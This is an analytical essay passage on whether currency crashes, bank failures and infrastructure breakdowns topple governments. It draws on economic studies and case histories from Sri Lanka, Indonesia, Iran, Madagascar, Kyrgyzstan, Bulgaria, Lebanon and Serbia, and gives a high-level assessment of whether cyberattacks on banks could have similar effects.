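Including scheduled handovers exaggerates the effect if crashes cluster near the end of presidential terms, as Mexico's did, and this may partly explain why presidents seemed so vulnerable. Without such clustering, including them does not necessarily exaggerate the effect, because scheduled handovers happen in ordinary periods too.

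Politicians' choice of when to devalue distorts the figures in the other direction. *Elections and Devaluations* (Frankel 2024) describes how governments spend their reserves to prop up a currency until an election is over. Nigeria devalued the naira two weeks after a new president's inauguration in 2023, and Javier Milei more than halved the official value of Argentina's peso two days into his presidency. Egypt waited until three months after President Sisi's re-election. In an earlier study that Frankel cites, 77% of devaluations in presidential democracies came in the first two years after a change of government.

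New leaders can blame a crash on their predecessors and have years before the next vote. If many crashes happen when they suit the leader best, the average crash is less dangerous for leaders than one that takes them by surprise. An attacker would have no reason to wait for a time that suits the leader.

Coups raise the same problem of cause and effect. Edwards and Santaella studied 48 devaluations in developing countries between 1954 and 1971 and classed 18 as failures because the gains soon disappeared. Coup attempts followed nine of the 18. In Ghana, Prime Minister Kofi Busia devalued the cedi at the end of December 1971, and the army overthrew him about two weeks later.

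But Edwards and Santaella argue that political weakness makes devaluations fail, because a weak government cannot hold down spending. Argentina in 1962 shows how hard it can be to separate cause from effect. The peso went into crisis that March and the army removed President Frondizi within days, but the generals were mainly angry that he had let followers of the exiled Juan Perón win provincial elections.

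### How a crash reaches households and elites

The most obvious way a currency crash could bring down a leader is by raising prices. If a currency loses half its value, a tonne of imported wheat costs twice as much in local money, and wages take months or years to catch up. Frankel thinks this is not the main problem, because by the 1990s import prices in developing countries rose by much less than the currency fell.

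He puts more weight on debt. Suppose a bus company earns pesos and borrows $1 million when a dollar costs one peso. If the dollar rises to two pesos, the company owes two million pesos but earns no more from tickets. It may go bankrupt, lay off its drivers and default on its bank loan, and when thousands of firms default, the banks fail too. This debt effect often turns a devaluation into a recession, even though textbooks predict that a cheaper currency will help exporters and speed up growth.

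Savings in the local currency also lose much of their value. Dollar accounts may be no safer, because a bank short of dollars may freeze them or convert them into local money at a poor rate.

The fourth route is rationing. When a central bank runs out of foreign currency, importers cannot pay for fuel and medicine at any price, so petrol stations, hospitals and power plants run short. Frankel found that large losses of reserves without a devaluation had no significant effect on leaders' survival in office. This makes sense if the public notices the losses only when shortages begin.

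Burke's estimates suggest that the recession alone could account for most of the political damage. In his data, one percentage point less growth raises the chance that a leader loses office in the next year by about 1.1 points. If a crash cuts growth by five or six points, the risk rises by about six points, close to Frankel's six or seven extra departures per 100 crashes. Coups and other irregular exits also become more likely, by about half a point for each point of growth lost, from a base of under 4% a year. But Burke's estimates come mainly from falls in export prices and in trading partners' growth, and applying them to a crash assumes that a deep recession works like several mild ones added together, which is a guess.

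He also found that governments jail or execute more opponents in years of weak growth. Some leaders may therefore stay in power after a crash by using force, and a count of departures would miss those cases.

In selectorate theory, a currency crash differs from a blackout because it damages private goods as well as public ones. A dictator's supporters can buy generators during a blackout, but many of them hold contracts, salaries and bank balances in the falling currency. Governments with several exchange rates often reward allies by selling them dollars at the cheap official rate, which they can't do once the dollars run out. A general then has good reason to doubt that the leader can keep paying him.

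Some supporters gain, though, because people who export oil, smuggle goods or can still get dollars at the official exchange rate grow richer compared with everyone else. A leader whose inner circle earns foreign currency may be quite safe while the public becomes poorer.

### What voters do

Two studies have looked at elections instead of leaders' departures. In *Do Exchange Rates Influence Voting?*, Quinn, Sattler and Weymouth (2023) examined up to 412 elections in 59 democracies between 1972 and 2017. On average, incumbents' vote share was about 1.2 percentage points lower when the real exchange rate, which adjusts for price differences between countries, fell by 10%. If the relationship holds for bigger falls, incumbents would lose about three points in a 25% crash, enough to decide a close election but not most elections. Currency changes explained only about 3% of the variation in how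 much incumbents' vote shares changed.

The penalty was also largest when the currency was already cheap. When it was very overvalued, voters were indifferent to a fall or even rewarded it, probably because an expensive currency destroys jobs in exporting industries. Quinn and colleagues found no significant effect in countries with a fixed exchange rate or the euro, perhaps because voters there blame a central bank. If so, they resemble the Californians who blamed their electricity company, not the governor, for the 2019 shutoffs.

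Uysal's master's thesis uses a larger set of 1,578 legislative elections in 176 countries between 1975 and 2019 to test whether governing parties lost office after the currency had fallen by 50% at some point in the three years before the vote. The summary result is that such falls make defeat more likely, mainly in middle-income countries. A separate analysis of 368 elections estimates that they reduce the governing party's share of the vote by about five percentage points.

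The first result is weaker than it sounds, because missing data reduced the main analyses to between 489 and 709 elections and the effect depends heavily on how much a country trades. In the best-fitting model, a shock more than doubles the odds of defeat where imports and exports together equal half of national output. The effect shrinks as trade grows and disappears at about 66% of output, almost exactly the sample median. The typical country in the data therefore shows no effect, and the average effect comes from countries that trade little. One possible explanation, from Frankel's work, is that a country with few exports needs a bigger fall in its currency to balance its international payments, which does more damage to anyone with dollar debts.

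### Food prices and unrest

A crash makes food more expensive, and many people trace the Arab uprisings of 2011 to the price of bread. Marco Lagi and colleagues at the New England Complex Systems Institute argued in 2011 that riots break out around the world once the United Nations' food price index passes a certain level. Their evidence was largely two price peaks, in 2008 and 2011. The index set a new record in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, but no comparable wave of uprisings followed.

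Later studies tried to separate cause from coincidence. Marc Bellemare compared monthly food prices with news reports of food riots from 1990 to 2011. Riots can raise prices by disrupting markets, so he used only the price changes that natural disasters had caused. Higher prices led to more unrest, but more volatile prices did not.

Researchers disagree about where this happens. Rabah Arezki and Markus Brückner found that rising world food prices led to more demonstrations and riots in low-income countries but had no clear effect in rich ones. Cullen Hendrix and Stephan Haggard studied 55 large cities in Africa and Asia and found that high world food prices increased protest in democracies but not in autocracies, which often subsidise food in cities and punish protesters.

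World prices are a poor guide to what people pay for food, because governments can use subsidies and export bans to hold local prices down. Todd Smith used local food prices in Africa instead and found that sudden rises made urban unrest more likely. Local prices are also more relevant to currency crashes, when food becomes more expensive in one country while the world price stays the same.

Much less evidence links prices to anything worse than riots. Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman studied swings in the prices of countries' exports and found that even large ones did not start new conflicts. Most of these studies look no further than food riots, which are an early step toward a government's fall.

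### Three crashes

#### Sri Lanka, 2022

Sri Lanka is the clearest recent case of a foreign currency shortage bringing down a leader, and the process took more than two years. President Gotabaya Rajapaksa won office in November 2019 and cut taxes within weeks. The pandemic then stopped tourism, and a sudden ban on chemical fertiliser in 2021 damaged the rice and tea harvests. The central bank spent its reserves to repay foreign loans and hold the rupee at about 200 to the dollar. Reserves fell from $7.6 billion at the end of 2019 to $1.9 billion in March 2022, and much of what remained was a Chinese credit line the government could not freely spend.

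By then importers could not get dollars. Drivers queued for petrol for hours and sometimes days, and some elderly people died in the queues. Hospitals ran short of drugs and postponed operations. On 7 March the central bank stopped defending the rupee, which fell to about 360 to the dollar by May. The state utility had too little fuel for its power plants and raised daily power cuts to 13 hours at the end of March.

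On 31 March a crowd gathered outside the president's private home. Almost the whole cabinet resigned three days later, and the central bank governor resigned the day after that. About 40 members of parliament left the governing coalition. On 12 April the government stopped paying its foreign debts. Protesters camped on the seafront in Colombo for the next three months. On 9 May government supporters attacked them, which set off a night of violence, and the president's brother Mahinda resigned as prime minister.

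At the end of June the government stopped selling fuel to ordinary motorists. On 9 July a huge crowd marched on the president's residence, and police and soldiers fired tear gas and warning shots but failed to stop it. The president had already left. He flew to the Maldives in an air force plane on 13 July and resigned from Singapore the next day, four months after the rupee's fall began.

Sri Lanka had 13-hour power cuts because a drought had reduced hydroelectric output and the country could not pay for the fuel to replace it. Repairing power lines would not have helped. The first big protest came at the same time as the cuts, so someone who studied only blackouts would count Sri Lanka as a government that fell after one, and would miss that the country could not pay for fuel.

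The regime itself survived. Parliament chose the next president, Ranil Wickremesinghe, with the votes of the Rajapaksas' party, and the army cleared the protest camp two days later. Voters turned against the old parties in the 2024 presidential election.

#### Indonesia, 1998

President Suharto had ruled Indonesia for 32 years when the Asian financial crisis reached it. The rupiah fell from about 2,400 to the dollar in mid-1997 to more than 15,000 at its worst point in January 1998. Firms with dollar debts collapsed, and output shrank by about 13% in 1998. An assembly full of Suharto's appointees still gave him another term in March 1998.

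In May 1998 the government raised fuel prices. Troops shot four students dead in Jakarta, and more than 1,000 people died in the riots that followed. Students then occupied the parliament building. The speaker, a longtime loyalist, told Suharto to resign, and 14 ministers refused to join a new cabinet. Suharto left office on 21 May, and Indonesia held free elections a year later, so this crash led to regime change as well.

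Suharto was 76 and had been seriously ill that winter, which fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's argument that supporters desert a leader who may not live to reward them. The crash may have brought him down because his rule already seemed close to its end.

#### Iran since December 2025

Iran's currency crisis was deeper than Indonesia's first appeared to be, and it ended very differently. On 28 December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran closed their stores after the rial fell to a record low of about 1.4 million to the dollar. The head of the central bank resigned the next day. Within two weeks, protests had spread to every province, and the protesters' demands had shifted from prices to ending the Islamic Republic.

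Iran's government shut down the internet on 8 January 2026, and security forces killed thousands of people over the following days. The government reported more than 3,000 dead, and human rights groups counted far more. No large part of the army, the police or the Revolutionary Guards changed sides, and the protests subsided. The Guards run businesses, sell oil and control smuggling routes, so many of the people defending the regime earned foreign currency while most Iranians were paid in rials.

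On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the regime carried on. A count of leaders who left office within six months of a currency crash could include Khamenei, although the attack, rather than the fall of the rial, removed him. The crash and the attack were not wholly separate, because President Trump had promised to help the protesters.

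The rial has since lost about half of its remaining value. On 28 November 2026 the dollar reached 2.99 million rials (299,000 tomans), and truckers were in the seventh day of a strike, according to *Iran’s Currency Nears 300,000 Tomans as Financial Restrictions Widen* (Mahoutchi, 2026). *Iran’s deepening economic crisis raises fears of renewed protests* (Deeb, 2026) reported spreading power cuts, and *Iranians describe growing anger at regime as currency hits record lows* (Israel National News, 2026) described soaring food prices and resentment of officials' privileges.

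These reports come from an exiled opposition group, the Syrian state news agency and an Israeli outlet, none of them friendly to Tehran, so their accounts of the public mood deserve some caution. Even so, they describe a government that still functions. Galestan (2026) reported in *Iran’s Regime Restructures Intelligence Apparatus as Currency Crisis Fuels Political Unrest* that parliament had just approved the outline of a reorganised intelligence ministry. Eleven months after the protests began, the regime was still in power, although the currency had lost more than half its value.

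### Could an attack on banks do the same?

Iran's case also allows a direct comparison, because hackers attacked its financial system six months before the protests. On 17 June 2025, during Iran's 12-day war with Israel, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had destroyed the data of Bank Sepah, a state bank that pays many military salaries. Branches closed, customers could not use their cards, and some petrol stations could not take payments. The next day the group took more than $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and sent it to addresses from which nobody can recover it.

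No uprising followed either attack. The war is one obvious reason, since many people had fled Tehran and had more urgent worries than money. The attacks also did a different kind of damage from a currency crash. Bank Sepah's customers temporarily lost access to their money, but the bank still owed it to them. Nobitex's loss was permanent, but it came to a few hundredths of one per cent of Iran's annual output, and the exchange promised to compensate its users.

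An outage and an insolvency can look the same to a customer at a cash machine. In an outage, the bank's loans and reserves still exist, and engineers can restore the records from backups. An insolvent bank has made loans that nobody will repay, and fixing its computers won't recover that money.

Financial failures in South Korea and Albania had very different political consequences. In April 2011 hackers wiped servers at Nonghyup, a South Korean bank with some 30 million customers, and many services stayed down for days. Prosecutors blamed North Korea, the bank recovered its records, and the government was never in danger. In early 1997 pyramid schemes collapsed in Albania. Perhaps two-thirds of the population had invested in them, and they owed nearly half of a year's national output. Crowds looted army depots, the government lost control of the south, and about 2,000 people died. The prime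 minister resigned in March, and the president left office after his party lost an election in June.

Governments in India and Nigeria have also caused something close to a payments failure themselves, and neither fell despite weeks of cash shortages. In November 2016 India cancelled 86% of its banknotes by value overnight, and people queued at banks for weeks. Four months later, the ruling party won a landslide in the country's largest state. Nigeria withdrew its old notes in early 2023 without printing enough new ones. Rioters attacked banks, yet the ruling party's candidate won the presidential election that February. Both governments could claim to be fighting corruption, and the Nigerian candidate had criticised the policy himself, so voters had reasons to be forgiving that they might not have after a bank hack.

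Argentina in December 2001 is the strongest evidence on the other side. After a run on the banks, the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned less than three weeks later, after riots in which dozens of people died, and the peso was still officially worth a dollar when he left. As at Bank Sepah, people had money in their accounts that they could not take out. But Argentina had been in recession for three years, and depositors rightly suspected that their dollars no longer existed. The next government converted their deposits into devalued pesos.

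An attacker would therefore have to use an outage to cause an insolvency, or convince people that an insolvency had happened. The most plausible way is to start a panic. If customers fear that a hacked bank has lost their money, they may rush to withdraw it from other banks too. A central bank can print as much of its own currency as they demand, at the risk of inflation, but it cannot print dollars. Suppose a country has $2 billion in reserves and its banks owe $6 billion in dollar deposits. Withdrawals of a third of those deposits would empty the reserves. If the country had $60 billion in reserves, the same withdrawals would use only about 3% of them.

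Stealing the reserves directly would be harder. In February 2016 hackers sent false orders to move nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and stole $81 million, about 0.3% of its reserves. The bank's governor resigned, but the government stayed in office. Sri Lanka's reserves fell by $5.7 billion, about 70 times the amount stolen from Bangladesh, before its president fled.

Destroying a bank's records and backups could do lasting harm, because nobody could then prove who owned what. No attack has yet done this to a large bank. A long outage could also bankrupt firms that cannot pay wages or suppliers, and their debts would remain after the outage ended. Both dangers grow with each week that payments stay down.

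Even an attack that caused a crash would usually leave the leader in place. Suppose, for illustration, that one serious bank attack in ten pushed a country into a crash. At Frankel's rates, 100 serious attacks would cause ten crashes, and about one extra leader would lose his job within six months. For a country with Sri Lanka's reserves in early 2022 the odds would be much worse, but its president was already in serious trouble without an attack.

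## Which governments fell after infrastructure failures?

Sri Lanka had 13-hour power cuts shortly before its president fled in 2022, but a shortage of dollars caused most of that crisis. In Madagascar in 2025, failing services set off the protests directly, and the president left the country 17 days later. Governments also fell after higher power tariffs in Kyrgyzstan in 2010, high electricity bills in Bulgaria in 2013, an explosion at the port of Beirut in 2020 and the collapse of a station canopy in Serbia in 2024.

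A government fell in all five of these cases, so they can show how anger about infrastructure brings down a government, but not how often it does.

### Madagascar, September and October 2025

In Madagascar, where three-quarters of the roughly 30 million people are poor, a state company called Jirama supplies both water and electricity. In September 2025 a protester in the capital, Antananarivo, said her power was off for about 12 hours a day, according to Mwanzo TV's *Madagascar imposes curfew after violent protests against water, power cuts*. CIVICUS Lens' *Madagascar's Gen Z uprising leads to uncertain future* reports cuts of up to 20 hours, with no running water during the day. President Andry Rajoelina compared criticism of the city's new cable car to early criticism of the Eiffel Tower. His government had spent $152 million on the cable car.

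The crisis began when three local politicians marched with jerrycans to protest about the water. On 19 September police arrested two city councillors, Clémence Raharinirina and Faniry Alban Rakotoarisoa, outside the Senate, where protest is forbidden. The two had applied for a permit to demonstrate on 25 September. The authorities released them but continued to prosecute them, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Military seizes power following sustained, deadly youth-led protests* (2025), which has the fullest dated account of the crisis. Capacity4dev's *Madagascar Country Focus Report* mentions three arrests, so the third marcher may also have been arrested.

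High school and university students, organising on social media as Gen Z Madagascar, protested on 25 September despite a ban the city's prefect had issued the day before. Police fired tear gas and rubber bullets and beat people. By the afternoon, looters were attacking shops and banks, and rioters had set fire to politicians' homes. At least five people died that day, according to hospital sources cited in allAfrica's *Deadly Protests Erupt in Madagascar Over Chronic Blackouts and Water Cuts* (2025). The authorities imposed a night curfew.

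On 26 September Rajoelina, who was in New York for the UN General Assembly, dismissed his energy minister for not doing his job. Hundreds of people marched again on 27 September, and there were clashes in three provincial cities. On 29 September he dismissed the prime minister and the whole cabinet, but by then the protesters wanted Rajoelina himself to resign, and a coalition of trade unions soon joined them. In the view of CIVICUS Lens, evidence of police violence brought more people onto the streets.

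Protest eased a little at the start of October, and the presidency claimed the movement was fading. A rally by Rajoelina's supporters on 4 October drew only hundreds. Two days later he made an army general, Ruphin Zafisambo, prime minister and offered a national dialogue. The first ministers he chose for the new cabinet came from the armed forces and the police, according to eNCA's *UN calls on Madagascar to avoid unnecessary force against protesters* (2025). The protesters rejected the dialogue on 8 October and gave him 48 hours to resign, UN News (2025) reported. On 9 October security forces used armoured vehicles and rubber bullets to keep a crowd of at least a thousand out of a symbolic square in the city centre.

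On Saturday 11 October, the army unit CAPSAT changed sides. Its soldiers released a video urging the army, gendarmes and police to "refuse to be paid to shoot our friends, our brothers and our sisters", as The Star (2025) reported, and told troops at the airport to stop all planes leaving. They then drove into the city, where the crowd cheered them. Their commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, said they had exchanged fire with security forces on the way and one of his men had died, according to FOX 21's *Madagascar's president says a coup is underway after soldiers joined anti-government demonstrations*.

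On 12 October CAPSAT claimed command of the entire military, according to Connor's *Elite army unit turns on President Rajoelina* (2025). The armed forces minister endorsed the unit's choice of army chief. Rajoelina's office called this an illegal attempt to seize power, and he left the country the same day, reportedly on a French military aircraft. On 13 October a group of gendarmes who backed the protests took over the gendarmerie. Soldiers tried to seize the state broadcaster, so Rajoelina could address the nation only on Facebook. He said he had gone to a safe place to protect his life, according to OPB's *Madagascar's president flees country in fear for his life after military rebellion* (2025).

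On 14 October he tried to dissolve the National Assembly from abroad. Its members impeached him anyway for deserting his post, with 130 votes in favour and one blank ballot. Randrianirina then announced outside a presidential palace, "We have taken power", according to Channels Television (2025). He took the oath as president on 17 October.

In those three weeks, each step from the service failure to the government's fall led to the next. Rajoelina made real concessions, dismissing a minister within a day and the whole cabinet within four, but each came after people had died and the demands had grown.

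### How many people died

The usual figure is at least 22 dead and more than 100 injured, which the UN human rights office published on 29 September. Amnesty International's *UN Human Rights Chief shocked by violent response* reproduces part of the UN statement, which describes some officers using live ammunition. The death toll includes people killed by looters and gangs as well as protesters and bystanders killed by security forces, so it is not a count of police killings alone.

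DW (2025) reported that Rajoelina's foreign minister "strongly" denied the UN figure without offering another. On 8 October Rajoelina said that 12 people had died, all of them looters and vandals. That description is hard to believe, because CIVICUS Monitor lists a one-month-old baby who died from tear gas. Amnesty International's annual report, *The State of the World's Human Rights*, repeats the UN figure and found that the authorities had held nobody in the security forces accountable.

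Randrianirina's government has adopted the UN's count of 22 deaths. On 25 September 2026 it unveiled a memorial to the 22 beside a lake in the capital, according to allAfrica's *Les autorités commémorent la révolte populaire de 2025* (2026). The men who overthrew Rajoelina have a motive to accept a high figure, just as he had an obvious motive to report a low one. But the true total is probably a little higher, because the UN published its count 12 days before CAPSAT's mutiny and so could not include the soldier who died on 11 October or anyone else who died after September.

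### Why CAPSAT could decide the outcome

CAPSAT is the French acronym for the army's personnel, administrative and technical services corps. This non-combat unit runs personnel records, pay and logistics, which gives it influence over every other unit.

CAPSAT had also helped bring down a president in 2009. Early that year Rajoelina, then the mayor of Antananarivo, led a three-month opposition movement against President Marc Ravalomanana. Soldiers at CAPSAT's base mutinied in March in protest at the crackdown, Ravalomanana lost control of the security forces, and Rajoelina took power. Colonel Lylison René de Rolland, who helped lead that mutiny, stood beside Randrianirina in October 2025, according to The Standard's *The Madagascar colonel who sent the president fleeing and took power* (2025).

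The grievances in 2009 were that Ravalomanana had closed Rajoelina's television station and that his government had been negotiating to lease a vast area of farmland to a South Korean company, not blackouts. Ravalomanana and Rajoelina both fell after security forces had killed protesters and CAPSAT had refused to take part in the repression. Power cuts played a part in only one of the two crises, so they cannot be the main reason Malagasy presidents fall this way.

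The precedent probably made the second mutiny easier. A soldier who refuses orders alone risks prison, so he needs to believe others will refuse too. Soldiers and police in Antananarivo already knew that CAPSAT could bring down a president and that the mutineers could fare well afterward.

CAPSAT also had its own quarrel with Rajoelina. The political risk analyst Rose Mumanya says in DW's *Why is the CAPSAT army unit so influential?* (2025) that Rajoelina had placed loyalists in other units to prevent a repeat of 2009, but that CAPSAT stayed independent of him. She adds that many of the business and political elites close to the unit had grown suspicious of him over the previous three or four years. Randrianirina had a personal grievance. In November 2023, shortly before the presidential election, the authorities arrested him on accusations of plotting a coup, and a court later gave him a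 one-year suspended sentence. After his release, the army left him without duties.

CAPSAT's officers also had little reason to fear losing their place under a new leader, because he was their own commander.

The size of the protests seems to have mattered less than the army's choices. The conflict-monitoring group ACLED counted more protests in Madagascar in September 2025 than in almost any month since its records began in 1997, but eNCA reports that there were even more before the 2023 election. The opposition boycotted that election, the army stayed loyal and Rajoelina won. The comparison is rough, because the uprising covered only six days of September 2025 and a count of protests does not measure how many people came. But it suggests that a larger wave of protest can fail where a smaller one succeeds, if the soldiers act differently.

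### Coup or revolution?

Randrianirina denied that he had carried out a coup, arguing that in a coup soldiers storm the palace and shed blood. He also had some legal cover. Under the constitution, the president of the Senate takes over when the president abandons office, but the Senate had just removed its president, General Richard Ravalomanana, an ally of Rajoelina. The High Constitutional Court used the vacancy to invite Randrianirina to take power, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *The Madagascar upheaval*.

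Southern Africa's regional bloc accepted the court's role and did not suspend Madagascar, although it had suspended the country in 2009. The African Union called the takeover unconstitutional and suspended Madagascar. International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025) notes that Randrianirina announced the suspension of the constitution and of the court that then gave him the presidency, though he later let the court continue working.

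Jonathan Powell, co-author of the Powell and Thyne coup count, and Salah Ben Hammou call the episode a "coupvolution", a popular uprising that ends in a coup. Rajoelina's removal was irregular because he lost power outside the legal rules, whatever the court decided afterwards. It was also a regime change, because an unelected officer replaced an elected president. The change may prove temporary if Madagascar holds free elections.

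### The same power cuts a year later

The new rulers promised to fix Jirama, and Randrianirina made investigating the company one of his first priorities. The power supply improved slightly after he took over, but not for long. On 3 October 2026 the power failed when he spoke at an exhibition of photographs of the uprising, which Gen Z activists had organised. He gave his speech in the dark, and Jirama apologised, according to allAfrica's *Délestage en plein discours présidentiel* (2026).

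Three weeks later the capital lost power for at least eight hours, from Saturday night until around midday on Sunday (Mandimbisoa R., *Électricité : les mêmes coupures et les mêmes justifications un an après*, 2026). Jirama blamed faulty circuit breakers. On 26 October Randrianirina said the state had put 1,000 billion ariary, a little over $200 million, into Jirama in a year without significantly improving the service (allAfrica, *Ce n'est pas sous la pression de Facebook qu'on prend les décisions*, 2026). He appealed to Jirama's staff to show patriotism.

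Prime Minister Mamitiana Rajaonarison said the government had restored water to more than 700,000 people in the capital despite two cyclones and higher oil prices (Mandimbisoa R., 2026, *Gouvernement : Mamitiana Rajaonarison dresse un bilan positif de son premier semestre*). The shortfall in electricity generation was also somewhat smaller than a year earlier. But load-shedding continued, especially in the dry season, and customers feared higher tariffs (allAfrica, 2026, *Un bout du tunnel encore loin*).

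Randrianirina was still in power. The city, utility and season were the same as in September 2025, and the cuts were similar, so the different outcome must be largely due to politics. Rajoelina had stayed in office through years of shortages before he fell, and Randrianirina had then stayed in office through another year of them.

The most obvious difference is that CAPSAT's commander is now the president, so the unit most able to remove a ruler is his own. He has also given some potential opponents official roles. The three politicians who carried jerrycans in 2025 now hold senior state posts, and at least one prominent Gen Z group has seats on the committees preparing a new constitution. allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026) describes Rajoelina's former supporters as in exile or in prison and reports that most of his members of parliament have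 gone over to the military.

The same article puts the presidential election in late 2027, which gives critics a date to wait for. It also claims that members of parliament never voted to impeach Rajoelina, although several other accounts report that they did so on 14 October. The claim probably refers to a criminal case over public money.

Nciko wa Nciko of Amnesty International argues in *Un an après le coup d'État militaire* that Randrianirina has used the law much as Rajoelina did, to repress dissent and to pursue his opponents in the name of fighting corruption. Randrianirina has also dismissed a prime minister and an entire cabinet, as Rajoelina did in September 2025, but he did it when no uprising was under way. Rajoelina's dismissals came too late to calm protesters mourning their dead.

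So far, Madagascar has had similar power cuts under two rulers, and only the one who had lost the army's support fell. But Randrianirina has been in power for only about a year, and a new government can blame its predecessor for a while. If he falls over power cuts in 2027, the contrast will look weaker.

### Four other governments

#### Kyrgyzstan, 2010

Kurmanbek Bakiyev became president of Kyrgyzstan after an uprising in 2005. In the winter of 2008–09 the country's main reservoir ran low and the government rationed electricity, leaving many homes without power for hours every day. Bakiyev stayed in office and won an election in July 2009 that foreign observers criticised.

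The electricity was back on by the time Kyrgyzstan's president, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, fell in 2010. On 1 January that year his government doubled the price of electricity, with another increase due in July, and heating bills rose even faster. It also sold the company that distributed electricity in the north, including the capital, Bishkek, for about $3 million. Many people thought the price was far too low and suspected that the president's son Maxim was behind the buyer.

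Protests began in the town of Naryn in the following weeks. On 6 April a crowd seized the regional government building in Talas, and police arrested several opposition leaders that night. Thousands of people gathered in Bishkek the next day, and guards at the main government building fired on them. Almost 90 people died. That night the guards gave up the building and Bakiyev fled to his home region in the south. The army did not defend him. Russia had already turned against him. Its state television ran hostile coverage in March, and it imposed new duties on its fuel exports in April. Bakiyev left for Kazakhstan on 15 April and resigned.

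Kyrgyzstan's interim government reversed the tariff increases. In June, fighting between ethnic Kyrgyz and Uzbeks in the south killed more than 400 people. Later that month, voters approved a constitution that moved power from the president to parliament. Kyrgyzstan therefore went through both an irregular removal of its leader and a regime change.

#### Bulgaria, 2013

In January 2013 Bulgarians received unusually high electricity bills for December. Prices had risen by about 13% the previous summer, and Bulgaria was the poorest country in the European Union. People burned their bills in the streets, and by 17 February tens of thousands were protesting in more than 30 towns.

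Three companies with Czech and Austrian owners distributed Bulgaria's electricity, and protesters at first denounced them as monopolies. Within weeks the anger spread to Prime Minister Boyko Borisov, probably because a state regulator set the prices and people believed that politicians protected the companies. Californians' anger at their utility in 2019 did not spread to their head of government.

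Borisov dismissed his finance minister on 18 February. On 19 February he promised lower prices and threatened to revoke the licence of one of the companies, but police and protesters clashed in Sofia that evening, leaving several people bleeding. He announced his resignation the next morning, saying he would not lead a government under which the police beat people.

Police killed nobody, but at least three men died after setting themselves on fire in February in protests against poverty and corruption. Neither the army nor the police turned against the government. Borisov's party governed alone without a majority, so there was no coalition partner to leave. His resignation led to an early election in May, in which his party came first but could not form a government. He was prime minister again by November 2014.

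#### Lebanon, 2020

On 4 August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, a chemical used in fertiliser and explosives, blew up in a warehouse at the port of Beirut. The explosion killed about 220 people, injured some 7,000 and left around 300,000 homeless. Officials had kept the chemical there since 2014 despite repeated warnings, and security officials had written to the president and prime minister about it two weeks before the explosion.

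Lebanon's currency had already lost about 80% of its value since the previous autumn, when mass protests forced out an earlier cabinet. The prime minister, Hassan Diab, had been in office for less than seven months. On 8 August protesters stormed several ministries and one police officer died. Four ministers resigned over the next two days, others were ready to follow, and on 10 August Diab announced that the whole cabinet was resigning.

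Prime Minister Hassan Diab's cabinet resigned after the 2020 Beirut port explosion, but this changed little. The parties could not agree on a successor, so Diab stayed on as caretaker for 13 months. President Michel Aoun served out his term, and the parties that had appointed the cabinet kept their seats in parliament. Ordinary Lebanese had most reason to blame those parties, which had run the port and the rest of the state for decades.

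#### Serbia, 2024 to 2025

On 1 November 2024, the concrete canopy of the railway station in Novi Sad, Serbia's second-largest city, fell on people below. Fourteen people died that day and two later in hospital. A consortium led by Chinese companies had just renovated the station, and the government had kept much of the contract secret. Protesters blamed corruption for the deaths.

The construction minister resigned within days. On 22 November men attacked drama students in Belgrade who were standing in silence for the victims, and students responded by occupying their faculties. Within weeks, most of the country's state universities had stopped teaching. On the night of 27 January men with baseball bats attacked students in Novi Sad and broke a young woman's jaw. The prime minister, Miloš Vučević, resigned the next day.

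The protests kept growing, and on 15 March as many as 300,000 people gathered in central Belgrade. But the police, the army and the ruling party's allies in parliament stayed loyal, and in April parliament elected a new cabinet led by the same party. President Aleksandar Vučić, who holds most of the real power, was still in office at the end of 2025.

### What the five falls have in common

| Country and dates | Trigger | Deaths | Who withdrew support | Outcome |
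|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madagascar, 25 September to 14 October 2025 | Water and power cuts | At least 22 by 29 September | CAPSAT, then the rest of the army and the gendarmerie | Irregular removal and regime change |
| Kyrgyzstan, 6 to 15 April 2010 | Higher electricity and heating tariffs | Almost 90 | Guards and army; Russia | Irregular removal and regime change |
| Bulgaria, January to 20 February 2013 | High electricity bills | At least 3, by self-immolation | Nobody whose support the government needed | Cabinet resignation, then an early election |
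| Lebanon, 4 to 10 August 2020 | Port explosion | About 220 in the explosion, 1 in the protests | Four ministers | Cabinet resignation |
| Serbia, 1 November 2024 to 28 January 2025 | Collapse of a station canopy | 16 in the collapse | Nobody whose support the president needed | Cabinet resignation |

Of the five governments, only Madagascar's fell because a service had stopped working. Kyrgyz and Bulgarian protesters had electricity and objected to its price, and the disasters in Beirut and Novi Sad were sudden accidents that killed people. None of these cases is much like the hacking of a power grid. Madagascar comes closest, but its people had lived with failing supplies for years before September 2025, whereas an attack on a reliable grid would come without warning.

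In every country, people already thought their rulers were stealing, and the triggering event gave them an example anyone could understand. Malagasy families without water could see the cable car overhead. Kyrgyz families paid twice as much for electricity after the government had sold off the company that supplied it. In Beirut and Novi Sad, there was a paper trail of ignored warnings or secret contracts. A foreign attack might offer no such example unless it exposed officials who had neglected the defences.

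Violence against protesters drew more people into the protests in three of the five countries. In Madagascar it turned a protest about water into a demand for the president's resignation, and in Kyrgyzstan the arrests in April brought thousands of people to the capital. In Serbia the attackers were mostly supporters of the ruling party, and each attack led to a larger protest. In Bulgaria the protests were already large when police beat people in Sofia, and Borisov resigned before it was clear whether the protests would grow. In Lebanon the cabinet was collapsing regardless of the violence.

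Desertion by the army decided the outcome only where the president refused to leave. Rajoelina and Bakiyev each fell when the armed men around them stopped fighting. Lebanon's prime minister fell after ministers resigned. In Bulgaria and Serbia, the prime minister resigned while the police still obeyed him and his party was still united, and his resignation helped the party. Borisov returned to office within two years, and Vučić remained Serbia's president after his prime minister resigned. The fall of a cabinet may therefore help the real rulers stay in power, as Smirnov and colleagues suggested leadership changes do in autocracies.

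These patterns do not show what makes a government likely to fall, because governments that survived may share them. Cuba's government, for example, survived very long blackouts despite old grievances and harsh repression.

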